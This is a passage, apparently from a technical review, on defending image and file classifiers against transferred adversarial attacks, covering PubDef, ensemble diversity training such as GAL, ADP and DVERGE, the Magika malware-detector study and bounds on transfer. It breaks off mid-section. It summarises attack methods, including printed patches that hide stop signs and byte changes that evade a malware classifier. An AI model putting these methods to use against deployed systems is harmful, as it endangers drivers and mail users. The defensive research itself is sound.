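For each dataset, the test combined 24 public models, half normally trained and half defended, with 11 attack algorithms, for a total of 264 attacks. Each cell in the table gives clean accuracy and then adversarial accuracy, in percent. Adversarial accuracy is the accuracy under the attack that lowered it most. The comparison model with ordinary adversarial training is the best model on RobustBench, a public collection of defended models, that shares PubDef's architecture. DVERGE and TRS are methods for training ensembles whose members fail on different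 inputs, and here both also include adversarial training.

| Defense | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.3 / 0.0 | 81.5 / 0.0 | 80.4 / 0.0 |
| Adversarial training | 85.3 / 68.8 | 68.8 / 32.8 | 63.0 / 36.2 |
| DVERGE | 87.6 / 59.6 | 6.3 / 2.1 | not trained |
| TRS | 86.9 / 66.7 | 63.9 / 39.1 | not trained |
| PubDef | 96.1 / 88.6 | 76.2 / 50.8 | 78.6 / 63.0 |

PubDef had the highest adversarial accuracy on all three datasets, and its clean accuracy was within two points of the undefended model's on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. On CIFAR-100 it lost about five points of clean accuracy, and the worst attack fooled it on almost half of the images. An attacker who can try several attacks on the same image could succeed more often than in these results, as with Tramèr's 20 attacks.

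The comparison with the two ensemble methods gives PubDef an advantage because only PubDef trained on examples from the pool of public models that supplied the test attacks. DVERGE scored very low on CIFAR-100 because its training failed, since its designers built it for CIFAR-10. The researchers lacked the computing power to train either ensemble method on ImageNet.

A variant called Frozen TRS gives a fairer comparison because it uses the same kind of information as PubDef. It penalizes the model during training for having gradients similar to those of the fixed public models. On CIFAR-10 it reached 49.9% adversarial accuracy, compared with 30.1% for TRS without adversarial training and 88.6% for PubDef. Training directly on adversarial examples from the public models worked much better than training the model to differ from them.

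### Which differences between sources matter

Sitawarin and colleagues tested which sources PubDef needed by leaving out one type at a time on CIFAR-10. They also chose sources at random, and the table gives averages for those trials. All figures are percentages.

| Sources used in training | Clean accuracy | Adversarial accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One selected model of each type | 96.1 | 88.6 |
| No normally trained model | 95.4 | 83.4 |
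| No ℓ∞-trained model | 95.3 | 80.6 |
| No ℓ2-trained model | 95.0 | 60.1 |
| No corruption-trained model | 94.9 | 56.9 |
| One random model of each type | 95.0 | 77.3 |
| Four random models of any type | 95.2 | 62.9 |

Leaving out the ℓ2 or corruption type lowered accuracy by about 30 points, while leaving out either of the others lowered it by 5 to 8. These runs had only three sources, so the researchers repeated them with an extra model of a remaining type in place of the missing one. The same two types still mattered most, although omitting the corruption type reduced accuracy noticeably less than before. Adding more models of every type, for a total of 8, 12 or 24 sources, raised adversarial accuracy by only about one point and lowered clean accuracy by about one.

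Sources therefore add useful diversity when they produce kinds of perturbation that the other sources do not cover. This coverage can be one-way. A model trained against a single ℓ2 source had over 80% accuracy against attacks from ℓ∞ sources, but training against an ℓ∞ source gave little protection against attacks from ℓ2 sources. Training against a corruption source likewise protected against attacks from normal sources. A source that produces strong attacks may still add little to training. ℓ∞ sources produced the strongest attacks overall, yet PubDef lost only eight points without them.

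The choice of model within each type also matters. Picking a random model of each type gave 77.3%, 11 points below the selection rule. Four random models of any type did worse than ordinary adversarial training, which reached 68.8%.

Later work also supports sorting models by how they were trained. In an experiment by Wang and colleagues, sharing a defense with the target helped the attacker more than sharing its architecture. They attacked an adversarially trained ResNet-50 using PGD at ε = 4/255. Examples from an undefended ResNet-50 fooled it on 0.4% of images, while examples from adversarially trained models with three other architectures fooled it on 6.8% to 7.4%. In *Defense That Attacks*, at ε = 16/255, adversarially trained targets averaged 48.1% accuracy on examples from undefended models and 13.2% on examples from adversarially trained ones.

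The evidence conflicts on whether defended sources also work better against undefended targets. In *Defense That Attacks*, undefended targets had 26.6% accuracy against attacks from defended sources, compared with 32.9% against attacks from undefended sources. Fenaux and colleagues found the opposite. On CIFAR-10, undefended sources gave undefended targets an average error rate of 77.4%, while defended sources reached at most 28.2%. Perturbation budgets may explain much of the conflict. Fenaux and colleagues used 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet, well below the 16/255 at which Wang and colleagues warned that noise alone may confuse unrelated models. A defender who expects small budgets should not train only against defended sources.

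### Unfamiliar sources and algorithms

PubDef trained on only three or four of the 264 attacks, and all of those used PGD. The next table groups the attacks by whether training included their source model and their algorithm, and gives the percentage accuracy under the worst attack in each group.

| Attacks in the test | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same attacks as in training | 90.3 | 52.6 | 70.6 |
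| PGD on new source models | 90.3 | 52.6 | 68.6 |
| New algorithms on the training sources | 90.3 | 50.8 | 63.0 |
| New algorithms on new source models | 88.6 | 50.8 | 63.0 |

Accuracy fell by less than two points on the two CIFAR datasets. On ImageNet, it fell by 2.0 points with new source models and 7.6 with new algorithms, so adding a second algorithm to training might help more there than adding sources. However, the defender already knew something about the new source models, because the selection rule involves testing the model against every public source before choosing a set.

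Sitawarin and colleagues suspect that PubDef generalizes so well because transferred examples occupy only a small part of the space within the perturbation budget. They compared the directions in which different attacks perturbed the same image. Average cosine similarity was 0.23 among attacks from ℓ∞ sources, 0.24 among those from ℓ2 sources and 0.17 between the two types. In three sample images, about 15 directions accounted for 90% of the variation among attacks from either type of source. But the researchers acknowledge that this explanation does not cover attacks from normally trained sources, among which similarity was only 0.04.

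Generalization across algorithms may also depend on the task. *Deepfake detectors are DUMB* (2026) reports on detectors of AI-generated faces trained on PGD examples. One of them, UCF, resisted PGD almost completely, but FGSM still succeeded 24.1% of the time and a third attack, FPBA, 37.9%. Training on many sources and algorithms left some detectors weaker against particular attacks, which the researchers take as a sign that using too many can harm training.

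An attacker can also craft one example on several public models at once. Sitawarin and colleagues tried this with three sets of four sources. PubDef kept 91.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under the best of the 33 resulting attacks, which was weaker than the best attack from a single source. Later attacks use larger pools of models. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) found in *Scaling Laws for Black-box Adversarial Attacks* that transfer keeps improving as the attacker adds source models, including against defended classifiers. The attack in *Use as Many Surrogates as You Want* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) varies which four of 20 public models it uses at each step, which improved transfer by 8.5% over earlier attacks with the same computation. PubDef's result with four fixed sources is little evidence of how it would fare against either method.

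### What training costs

Since the sources stay fixed, the defender can craft PubDef's examples in advance and reuse them. Let T be the time for one pass through the data with ordinary adversarial training, and N the number of passes. The approximate costs are:

- Ordinary adversarial training: NT
- PubDef: 16T + 0.2NT

Generating the examples accounts for the 16T. The researchers used four sources and made four versions of each image per source, each from a different random starting point. Each version took ten PGD steps, about as much work per image as one pass of adversarial training, so the total is 4 × 4 × T. Training itself accounts for the 0.2T per pass when each batch uses one randomly chosen attack.

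For 50 passes, PubDef takes 16T to make the adversarial examples and 10T to train on them, or 26T in total, compared with 50T for adversarial training. The two methods take the same time at 20 passes, and PubDef is slower with fewer. Training a second model on the stored examples would take only 10T, which helps a defender who has to try several settings. Making one version of each image instead of four reduces the initial 16T to 4T, and it lowered adversarial accuracy by only 0.5 points on CIFAR-10 and 0.2 on ImageNet.

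The formula leaves out some of the computation. The two methods that worked best on ImageNet, training on all attacks at once and weighting them by their recent loss, take longer per pass than picking one attack at random. The selection rule also requires test attacks from every public model, and another training run if it replaces a source model.

### Attackers who train their own source

PubDef's defender knows which models the attacker can use, but an attacker with suitable data could repeat PubDef's training on the same public models and use the resulting copy as a source model. None of the 264 attacks came from such a copy, and Sitawarin and colleagues warn that a well-funded attacker might bypass the defense by training a private source model.

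Some later work tests defenses against this attacker. *Towards Model Resistant to Transferable Adversarial Examples via Trigger Activation* (2025) proposes a defense against transferred attacks and tests it with source models trained the same way as the target. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, the better of its two versions averaged 65.1% accuracy over four attacks, slightly below the 67.3% of ordinary adversarial training.

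Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, studied transferred attacks on Magika, the Google classifier that identifies attachment types so Gmail can send each file to the right malware scanner. Google had published the same weights that Gmail used. The researchers first retrained Magika privately with a different random seed. An attacker who trained one source model of their own then succeeded 35% of the time by changing ten bytes, compared with 90% for an attacker with the real weights. Training more source models raised the attacker's success rate to nearly that of someone with the weights.

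They then trained a private model on examples crafted on the public one, which amounts to ensemble adversarial training with a single static model. The private model resisted small changes, but attacks that changed more bytes than the training examples had almost always succeeded. Clean accuracy fell from 99% to 97% when training allowed ten changed bytes, and to below 90% with fifteen. PubDef's small loss of clean accuracy on images may therefore not carry over to other kinds of data.

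Nasr and colleagues abandoned this approach because it reduced accuracy and an attacker could train source models the same way. Google instead deployed a version of Magika that scrambles each file's bytes with a secret key, using one round of the AES cipher, before the network processes them. An attacker who trained 512 source models with other keys had to change 50 bytes to succeed 20% of the time. The network is trained on bytes scrambled with one key, so replacing a leaked key would require retraining the network.

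A defender who fine-tunes a public model should include that model among the sources, even if it was built for a different purpose. *SW-ProxyCE* (2026) studies private brain-wave classifiers fine-tuned from a public encoder, a network that turns raw recordings into general-purpose features. Attacks crafted on the encoder alone can transfer to the private classifiers without any queries. PubDef's threat model covers only public models trained for the same task, so it would exclude this encoder.

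## Training ensemble members to fail on different inputs

The defenses in the last two sections train a single model to make the final decision. An ensemble usually averages the probabilities that its members give to each class. The attacker then has to change the average, which should be difficult if different perturbations fool different members.

Ordinary training does not make the members different enough to resist transferred attacks. In *DVERGE*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2020) trained ensembles of three, five and eight ResNet-20 networks on CIFAR-10 and attacked them with examples crafted on separate undefended ensembles. At ε = 0.03 (about 8/255), all three ensembles had 0% accuracy.

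Three methods from 2019 and 2020 train ensemble members to have different weaknesses. Gradient alignment loss diversifies the members' gradients, adaptive diversity promoting diversifies their predictions, and DVERGE diversifies the features they rely on.

### Gradient alignment loss

If two members' loss gradients point the same way, one perturbation raises both losses. Kariyappa and Qureshi (2019), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Ensembles with Diversity Training*, measure this alignment by cosine similarity:

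CS(g_a, g_b) = (g_a · g_b) / (‖g_a‖ ‖g_b‖)

Cosine similarity is 1 for gradients that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. The two four-pixel cat classifiers in the first section had weights (2, −3, 1, −2) and (1, −2, 2, −1), so their gradients had a cosine similarity of 0.89, and the attack crafted on one also fooled the other.

For a whole ensemble, the researchers use coherence, the highest cosine similarity between any two members. Two members could in principle reach −1. Five cannot all oppose one another, and the lowest coherence they can reach is −0.25. Coherence is also awkward to minimize, because it depends on only one pair at a time and the pair can change abruptly. The gradient alignment loss (GAL) replaces the maximum with a smooth approximation called LogSumExp:

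GAL = log Σ exp(CS(g_a, g_b)), summed over all pairs of members

If three pairs have similarities of 0.8, 0.1 and −0.2, coherence is 0.8 and only the first pair affects it. GAL is 1.42, and reducing it pushes all three pairs apart, with slightly more than half of the push on the most aligned pair. The training loss adds GAL to the members' average classification loss:

Loss = (1/N) Σ Lᵢ + λ · GAL

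A larger λ favors robustness over clean accuracy, and the researchers chose 0.5. For each batch, training computes every member's gradient with respect to the input, compares the gradients of every pair of members, and updates all the members together. The batches include noisy copies of the images so that the gradients differ near each image as well as at the image itself.

Kariyappa and Qureshi also had to replace ReLU, the activation function most image classifiers use, with leaky ReLU. ReLU has a slope of zero for every negative input, which leaves many zeros in the input gradients. Each zero makes its term in the dot product zero, and no training signal can pass back through that term. Leaky ReLU keeps a small slope for negative inputs.

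The experiments used ensembles of five ResNet-20 networks on CIFAR-10. The attacker knew the architecture and the training data, trained another ensemble of five networks, and crafted adversarial examples on it with five attack algorithms. The table gives accuracy in percent, with adversarial accuracy reported for whichever algorithm lowered it most.

| Training | Clean images | ε = 0.03 | ε = 0.09 |
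|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 88.9 | 8.6 | 3.2 |
| GAL | 84.0 | 50.0 | 11.7 |
| Ensemble adversarial training | 87.9 | 65.9 | 30.5 |
| Both | 84.7 | 71.3 | 46.3 |

GAL raised adversarial accuracy at ε = 0.03 by 41 points and lowered clean accuracy by about five. Ensemble adversarial training, which here used one static model of the same architecture, gave higher adversarial and clean accuracy than GAL. Combining the two methods gave the highest adversarial accuracy, with the largest advantage at the larger perturbation budget. Members trained with ensemble adversarial training alone had more aligned gradients than GAL-trained members, so misaligned gradients cannot explain why they outperformed GAL. They probably did so because each member had become harder to fool.

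Using different architectures did not replace diversity training. An ensemble of two ResNets and three smaller networks had 10.6% accuracy at ε = 0.03 with ordinary training and 42.4% with GAL, though the attacker's ensemble had the same mix. Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues (2026), in *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness*, found more benefit from varied architectures on MNIST when they measured how many distinct attacked inputs it takes to fool a given share of a pool of models. At ε = 0.05, a pool with varied architectures required substantially more inputs than pools that varied only the initial weights or the training settings. The two findings are compatible because an attacker can need more inputs to fool many separate models with varied architectures, while one input crafted on a similar mix may still fool their average.

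Later methods extend GAL. *PARL* (Alam, Datta and colleagues, 2021) penalizes similar gradients at every hidden layer. TRS also smooths the loss, because a gradient describes only how the loss changes very close to an image.

### Adaptive diversity promoting

*Improving Adversarial Robustness via Promoting Ensemble Diversity* (Pang, Xu and colleagues, 2019) introduces adaptive diversity promoting (ADP), which lets ensemble members agree on the correct class and diversifies only the probabilities they give to wrong classes. Earlier work had encouraged members to make different errors, but modern networks make few errors on their training data, and forcing more would lower accuracy.

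Those probabilities matter because one badly fooled member can change the average. Suppose two members give the correct class 60% and a wrong class, W, 30%. An attack makes the third member give W 95% and the correct class 2%. The average is then 52% for W and 41% for the correct class, so the ensemble predicts W even though only one member was fooled. If the other two members had put their 30% on other wrong classes, W would have averaged only 32%, and the attack would have failed.

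To measure diversity, ADP treats each member's wrong-class probabilities as a vector and scales it to length 1. Diversity is the squared volume of the shape that these vectors span:

diversity = det(MᵀM), where the columns of M are the scaled vectors

With three classes and two members, each vector has two entries and the "volume" is the area of a parallelogram. In the table, the correct class is "cat", and each cell lists the probabilities of cat, dog and frog.

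| Member 1 | Member 2 | Diversity |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 | 0 |
| 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.7, 0.1, 0.2 | 0.36 |
| 0.7, 0.3, 0 | 0.7, 0, 0.3 | 1 |

Identical vectors span no area, so their diversity is 0. In the middle row, the scaled vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.8, so the diversity is 1 − 0.8² = 0.36. Diversity reaches its maximum of 1 when the vectors are perpendicular, which here means that the two members never both assign probability to the same wrong class.

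The full training loss is

Loss = Σ Lₖ − α · H(average prediction) − β · log(diversity)

H is the entropy, which is high when a prediction spreads its probability over many classes. ADP needs this term because the classification loss alone would push every wrong-class probability to zero. The diversity term could not prevent this, since it depends only on the directions of the vectors, not their lengths. With both terms, the ideal solution for three members and ten classes has each member spread its remaining probability over three of the nine wrong classes, with no overlap between members. The method is called "adaptive" because this division can change from image to image.

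All the members train on the same batches, and each is updated using the shared loss until it converges, after which it is frozen. With five members, a pass through the data took 227 seconds instead of 204.

Pang and colleagues tested three ResNet-20 networks on CIFAR-10 with α = 2 and β = 0.5. The ensemble's clean error fell from 6.78% to 6.56%, although each member's error rose. Under ten-step PGD with full access at ε = 0.02, accuracy rose from 6.6% to 30.4%. Most of this gain came from the entropy term, since accuracy still reached 26.8% with β set to zero. Entropy alone made the members more diverse, but it also made them less confident. By the paper's formula, the ideal member at α = 2 assigns the correct class a probability of only about 59%. On CIFAR-100, where the remaining probability is spread over 99 wrong classes, accuracy at ε = 0.01 rose only from 11.7% to 18.3%.

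Other researchers later broke ADP with stronger attacks. Yang and colleagues found that transferred attacks could reduce its accuracy more than attacks with full access to the ensemble, which is a warning sign of gradient masking. At ε = 0.02, an ADP ensemble of eight models kept 4.9% accuracy under full-access attacks but only 0.4% under transferred attacks.

### DVERGE

DVERGE builds on a 2019 account of adversarial examples by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues, which holds that image datasets contain two kinds of feature that help a network predict the label. Robust features, such as the outline of a frog, survive small changes to the pixels. Non-robust features are patterns people don't notice, and a small perturbation can alter them. Networks trained separately on the same data tend to learn similar non-robust features, so the same perturbation fools them.

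Yang and colleagues isolate these features by "feature distillation". Take an image x of a frog and an unrelated image x_s of a ship. Within a budget ε of the ship, PGD searches for an image that produces nearly the same values as the frog at some layer of member i:

x′ᵢ = argmin_z ‖fᵢ(z) − fᵢ(x)‖², with ‖z − x_s‖∞ ≤ ε

Here fᵢ stands for the values at that layer. The result still looks like a ship to a person, but member i tends to classify it as a frog. It contains the non-robust features that member i associates with frogs.

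If another member also answers "frog", the two share a weakness. The researchers first considered maximizing the other member's loss on the label "frog", but that loss has no upper limit and training could diverge. They train the other member to answer "ship" instead, which gives it a definite goal. Each member i therefore minimizes

Σ Lᵢ(x′ⱼ, "ship"), summed over all other members j

The loss has no separate term for clean images, because the altered ship is close to the original. Training runs as follows:

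1. Train every member on clean images.
2. At the start of each pass through the data, pick a layer at random.
3. For each batch, draw a second batch at random and distill each member's features into it with ten PGD steps.
4. Update each member in turn on the images distilled from all the others, and continue with the next batch.

Like ensemble adversarial training, DVERGE trains each member on adversarial examples crafted on other models. In DVERGE, those models are the other members, which are training at the same time, so every pair of members continues to grow less alike. Because no member trains on examples crafted on itself, each can keep its own non-robust features, which improve accuracy on clean inputs, as long as the other members rely on different ones.

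Yang and colleagues tested whether attacks transferred within three-member ensembles by crafting PGD examples on each member and trying them on the other two. At ε = 0.03, 3% to 6% of the examples that fooled one DVERGE member fooled another. The share was 60% to 70% among ADP members and over 80% between two of the three GAL members.

The result depends on the budget used for distillation, which was 0.07 for three members. With 0.03, transfer between members rose only to 8–10%, but the ensemble's accuracy under transferred attacks fell from 53.2% to 4.2%. A large budget can also fail, as in an ensemble of five trained at 0.07, where 79% of the adversarial examples from one member fooled another. The researchers could not explain why. They used 0.05 for ensembles of five and eight.

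A defender who measures only transfer between members can choose the less robust ensemble. Distilling only from a late layer produced less transfer between members than distilling from an early one, but the late-layer ensemble was 32.8% accurate under transferred attacks, compared with 50.7% for the early-layer ensemble. Distilling from early layers had made each member harder to fool on its own.

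Making members individually stronger can make them more alike. *LOTOS* (Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, 2024) found that limiting how much each member's output can change with its input made the members more robust but also made attacks transfer more easily between them. LOTOS counteracts this by training the members' corresponding layers to differ, which raised accuracy under transferred attacks by six points for ensembles of ResNet-18 networks.

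### Comparing the three methods

Yang and colleagues retrained GAL and ADP for a common comparison on CIFAR-10. For each test image, they crafted 30 adversarial versions using three source ensembles and counted the image as correct only if the target classified all 30 correctly. In a second test, the attacker's source ensembles had the same defense as the target. The table gives accuracies in percent for ensembles of three ResNet-20 networks.

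| Method | What it diversifies | Training hours | Clean images | Transferred, undefended sources, ε = 0.03 | Transferred, same defense, ε = 0.03 | Full access, ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | Nothing | 1.0 | 93.9 | 0.0 | not tested | 1.1 |
| ADP | Wrong-class predictions | 2.0 | 92.8 | 0.0 | 1.4 | 9.3 |
| GAL | Loss gradients | 7.5 | 88.3 | 39.8 | 13.8 | 9.3 |
| DVERGE | Non-robust features | 10.5 | 91.3 | 51.0 | 23.8 | 37.4 |
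| PGD adversarial training | Nothing | 11.5 | 77.2 | 73.2 | not tested | 69.1 |

ADP takes little compute and keeps clean accuracy high, but gives no useful protection here. Its members evidently still failed together on attacked images, even though their predictions differed on clean ones. DVERGE beat GAL on every measure except training time. But an attacker who also trained an ensemble with DVERGE cut the defending ensemble's accuracy from 51.0% to 23.8%.

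None of the three methods reliably resists an attacker with full access. At ε = 0.03, DVERGE kept 2.2% accuracy, compared with 48.2% for PGD adversarial training. Each ensemble member still has weaknesses, even though they differ between members, and an attacker who can read all the weights can search for a perturbation that fools their averaged prediction.

Increasing the ensemble to eight members raised DVERGE's accuracy under attacks transferred from undefended models to 65.0% and lowered GAL's to 21.7%. DVERGE's clean accuracy stayed about the same. Each extra member also adds computation to every prediction.

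DVERGE can also be combined with PGD adversarial training, the combination that trailed PubDef in Sitawarin's comparison. An eight-member ensemble trained with both reached 85.0% accuracy on clean images and 76.8% under transferred attacks at ε = 0.03, compared with 79.4% and 74.9% for adversarial training alone. It did worse against attackers with full access, at 40.8% compared with 48.9%, but a defender who can keep the weights secret may accept that tradeoff.

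### Newer ensemble defenses

Recent methods put less emphasis on making members differ everywhere. Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Peers*, concentrate on images where the other members disagree, since there the remaining member can decide the outcome. Their method, CEAT, crafts adversarial examples on the whole ensemble and trains each member on them. It adds a penalty when a member's output on an attacked image differs from its output on the clean one. For member *a*, the penalty's weight depends on the probabilities h_b and h_c that the other two give to the correct class:

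weight = exp(μ · |h_b − h_c|)

With μ = 5, probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8 give a weight of 1.6, while 0.9 and 0.2 give 33.

On CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.031, CEAT kept 51.8% accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard set of four strong attacks. DVERGE kept 44.3%, ADP 36.1% and GAL 34.7%, all with adversarial training added. CEAT's disagreement weighting contributed little to this lead. Adversarial training against the whole ensemble, without any of CEAT's additions, already reached 56.4% accuracy under 20-step PGD, higher than every earlier method in the comparison. The additions raised this to 59.3%, and the disagreement weighting accounted for 0.8 points of the gain.

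*CEAR* (Sadig, Maleki and colleagues, 2026) trains each ensemble member with random noise of a different strength. It also adds noise when the ensemble classifies an input, partly to obscure the ensemble's gradients, but obscuring them would not stop an attack crafted on another model. More usefully, it computes a radius around each input within which the noise-averaged prediction should stay the same. This guarantee is statistical, but it does not depend on which model the attacker used.

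*AdROD* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) replaces the fixed ensemble with one that changes for every video frame, to defend the object detectors of self-driving cars against printed patches that hide objects such as stop signs. A hypernetwork, which is a network that outputs weights for another network, uses random numbers to make small changes to a standard detector, creating ten new detectors per frame. The hypernetwork is trained only on clean images, with a penalty for correlated weights. The random numbers also determine how each detector's input pixels are shuffled within small blocks, and each detector learns to detect objects in images shuffled its own way.

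Patches crafted on the undefended detector succeeded in 70.5% of frames when the ensemble had neither source of diversity. Different weights reduced this to 61.3%, different shuffles to 49.8%, and both together to 19.5%. An attacker who had the hypernetwork but not the random numbers reached 25.7% by crafting patches on two generated detectors. Patches crafted on ten were less successful, but they also hid the sign from the undefended detector in only 22.2% of frames. The attacker's optimization may have failed, so their lower success rate is limited evidence of robustness.

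Running ten detectors on every frame took about 13 times as long as running one, and cut an in-car computer's speed from 66.9 frames per second to 5.4. Wu and colleagues therefore offer a second mode that starts the ensemble only when a tracked object suddenly disappears. This mode averaged 13.9 frames per second during an attack. In a road test with a printed patch, the attack succeeded in 5.8% of frames in this mode, compared with 2.5% when the ensemble ran continuously.

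## How much protection different gradients can give

Gradient alignment loss assumes that one perturbation can do little harm to several members at once if their gradients point in different directions. If each member's loss is linear near the image, we can calculate the size of this protection with simple arithmetic.

### Perpendicular gradients

Let gᵢ be the gradient of member i's loss at the image. If the loss is linear, a perturbation δ raises it by gᵢ · δ. Suppose N members have perpendicular gradients, all of length G, and the budget ε limits the Euclidean length of δ. Against one member, the best perturbation follows that member's gradient and raises its loss by εG. Against all N, the best perturbation follows the sum of the gradients, which has length √N · G. Each loss then rises by

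ε · G² / (√N · G) = εG / √N

No perturbation can do better against all of them, because the N increases add up to at most √N · εG.

The attacker therefore needs √N times the budget to harm every member as much as a single-model attack harms one, or 2.24 times for five members. If the members vote, the attacker needs to fool only three of the five, and the factor falls to √3, or 1.73. If the members' linear scores are averaged, the factor is 2.24 again, because the average of five perpendicular gradients is 2.24 times shorter than each gradient. Using ten members instead of five would double the computation but raise the factor only to 3.16.

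The same limit applies to transferred attacks. A perturbation that follows a source model's gradient raises a target's loss by the amount that following the target's own gradient would, multiplied by the cosine similarity of the two gradients. If the gradients of an ensemble's N members are perpendicular to each other, no source gradient can have a cosine similarity above 1/√N with all of them. For five members, this limit is 0.45.

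### Per-pixel budgets

Most tests limit the change to each pixel instead, and perpendicular gradients may then give no protection. If two models that take a two-pixel image have gradients (1, 0) and (0, 1), and each pixel can change by at most ε, the perturbation (ε, ε) raises both losses by ε, the largest increase possible for either. With gradients (1, 1) and (1, −1), which are also perpendicular, an attacker can raise either loss by 2ε but can raise both together by only ε, using (ε, 0), because changing the second pixel raises one loss by as much as it lowers the other.

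| Gradients | Budget | Most for one model | Most for both at once | Extra budget needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) and (0, 1) | Euclidean | ε | 0.71ε | 1.41 times |
| (1, 0) and (0, 1) | Per pixel | ε | ε | None |
| (1, 1) and (1, −1) | Euclidean | 1.41ε | ε | 1.41 times |
| (1, 1) and (1, −1) | Per pixel | 2ε | ε | 2 times |

Both pairs have a cosine similarity of 0, so a training loss based on cosine similarity cannot distinguish them. Under a per-pixel budget, members gain protection by relying on the same pixels in conflicting ways, not by relying on different pixels. Gradients that look like independent random noise over many pixels fall between the two cases, with a protection factor of about √N.

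### Opposed gradients

When two members have opposite gradients, any perturbation that raises one loss lowers the other. A larger ensemble gets similar protection if its gradients sum to zero, because the changes in loss then also sum to zero and cannot all be positive. Five gradients of equal length sum to zero when every pair has a cosine similarity of −0.25, the lowest coherence that Kariyappa and Qureshi found possible for five gradients. An attacker who needs to fool only three of the five members can still succeed with 2.45 times the budget needed to fool one.

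Adam and Speciel (2020), in *Evaluating Ensemble Robustness Against Adversarial Attacks*, rate an ensemble by the share of directions that harm every member. For two gradients at an angle θ, the share is (π − θ)/2π, which is a half for identical gradients, a quarter for perpendicular ones and zero for opposite ones. For five perpendicular gradients, it is 1/2⁵, or about 3%. This small share protects only against random perturbations, because an attacker who follows the sum of the gradients always moves in a direction that harms all five members. The rating also doesn't account for how robust each member is. As Adam and Speciel point out, three undefended models can have a better rating than three copies of one adversarially trained model and still be easier to fool.

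Two accurate models cannot have exactly opposite gradients at every input. Suppose both models give cats positive scores and dogs negative ones. If their gradients were opposite and equally long everywhere, the sum of their scores would be the same for every input. But the sum must be positive for a cat and negative for a dog when both models classify them correctly.

*TRS* (2021) gives a more general theorem about why attacks transfer between accurate models. Suppose two binary classifiers each misclassify at most a fraction e of natural images, and an attack fools the first with probability 1 − d. The attack then fools the second with probability at least 1 − d − 2e − ρ, where ρ ranges from 0 to 1 and measures how far the distribution of attacked images differs from that of natural ones.

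However, the theorem gives a useful guarantee only for attacks that change what the image shows, which ordinary adversarial examples don't do. If an attacked image still shows its original class, the attack must find one of the first classifier's errors to fool it, and these make up at most a share e of natural images. An attack that finds them with probability 1 − d must have a ρ of at least 1 − d − e, which pushes the guaranteed probability below zero.

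### How much room an attacker has

Raising the required budget by a factor of 2.24 helps only if the attacker's budget is less than 2.24 times the original requirement. Tramèr and colleagues' count of mutually perpendicular perturbations gives a way to estimate the attacker's margin. For 30% of the images, they found more than 50 such perturbations that fooled an undefended Inception v3.

If k perpendicular perturbations must all align with one gradient, each can achieve on average only 1/√k of the best perturbation's effect. The researchers proved that this limit is exact for Euclidean budgets and extended it to per-pixel ones. For k = 50 this is 0.14, so on those images a perturbation with a seventh of the best attack's effect was enough. Five members with perpendicular gradients would weaken an attack by a factor of 2.24, but the attacker has a margin of about 7, and removing that margin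 would take about 50 members. This is a rough estimate because it treats the loss as linear and assumes the √N factor for a per-pixel budget.

On the same estimate, attacks can transfer only if the source model's gradient has a cosine similarity of at least 0.14 with the target's. Adam and Speciel expect independently trained models to have roughly perpendicular gradients even without diversity training, yet ordinary ensembles had 0% accuracy under transferred attacks in the DVERGE tests. Sitawarin's group measured a cosine similarity of 0.04 between attacks crafted on different normally trained models. That is too low for the linear estimate to explain why the attacks transfer, which suggests that the curvature of the loss also matters.

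### Why the gradient at the image is not enough

Suppose two models have the following losses near an image, where u and v are the changes to two pixels:

L₁ = u + 3v²

L₂ = v + 3u²

At the image itself, the gradients (1, 0) and (0, 1) are perpendicular. An attacker who has only the first model increases u. A step of 0.1 raises L₁ by 0.1 and L₂ by 0.03, but a step of 1 raises L₁ by 1 and L₂ by 3, so the larger step harms the second model more than the first.

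Tramèr and colleagues plotted the loss of an Inception v3 model, trained with single-step adversarial training, along its own gradient and along a direction taken from the gradient of another Inception model. The two directions were perpendicular, but examples crafted on the other model still transferred to the adversarially trained one.

*TRS* expresses the role of curvature in two bounds. A model is β-smooth if moving the input by a distance d changes its loss gradient by at most βd, so a linear loss has β = 0. The attacker crafts an example on model F to force a chosen wrong label t, with a Euclidean budget ε. The attack transfers if F and another model, G, both classify the clean image correctly and both answer t for the attacked one. The upper bound on the probability of transfer is

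P ≤ (ξ_F + ξ_G) / [ℓ_min − εB(1 + √((1 + S_max)/2)) − βε²]

It holds only while the denominator is positive. The lower bound is

P ≥ (1 − α) − (η_F + η_G) − [ε(1 + α) + c_F(1 − α)] / (c_G + ε) − [ε(1 − α) / (c_G + ε)] · √(2 − 2S_min)

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| ξ_F, ξ_G | Each model's average loss on clean inputs |
| ℓ_min | The lowest loss either model has for label t on any clean input |
| B | An upper limit on the length of both models' loss gradients |
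| S_max, S_min | The highest and lowest cosine similarity of the two loss gradients, over all inputs and labels |
| α | The highest rate at which the attack fails on F |
| η_F, η_G | Each model's error rate on clean inputs |
| c_F | The largest value, over all inputs, of (lowest loss for any label on the attacked input − loss for t on the clean input + βε²/2) / (length of F's gradient for t) |
| c_G | The smallest value of the same expression for G, with βε²/2 subtracted instead of added |

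In both bounds, similar gradients favor transfer, and a large β weakens the guarantee. For example, if both average losses are 0.05, with ℓ_min = 4, B = 2, ε = 0.5 and β = 1, the upper bound falls only from 5.7% for identical gradients to 4.9% for perpendicular ones. If β rises to 6, the bound for perpendicular gradients becomes 12.6%, and at β = 10 there is no guarantee. Perpendicular gradients without smoothness therefore do not ensure low transfer.

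The 5.7% figure would hold even for two copies of the same model, so the upper bound is informative only for models that already resist attacks crafted on themselves. Every successful attack transfers between two copies of one model, but the lower bound is still zero or less whenever c_G + ε is positive, because c_F is at least as large as c_G. The bounds identify the quantities that matter but do not predict transfer rates.

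### Training for smoothness as well

The TRS training method adds a penalty for each pair of members to the average classification loss:

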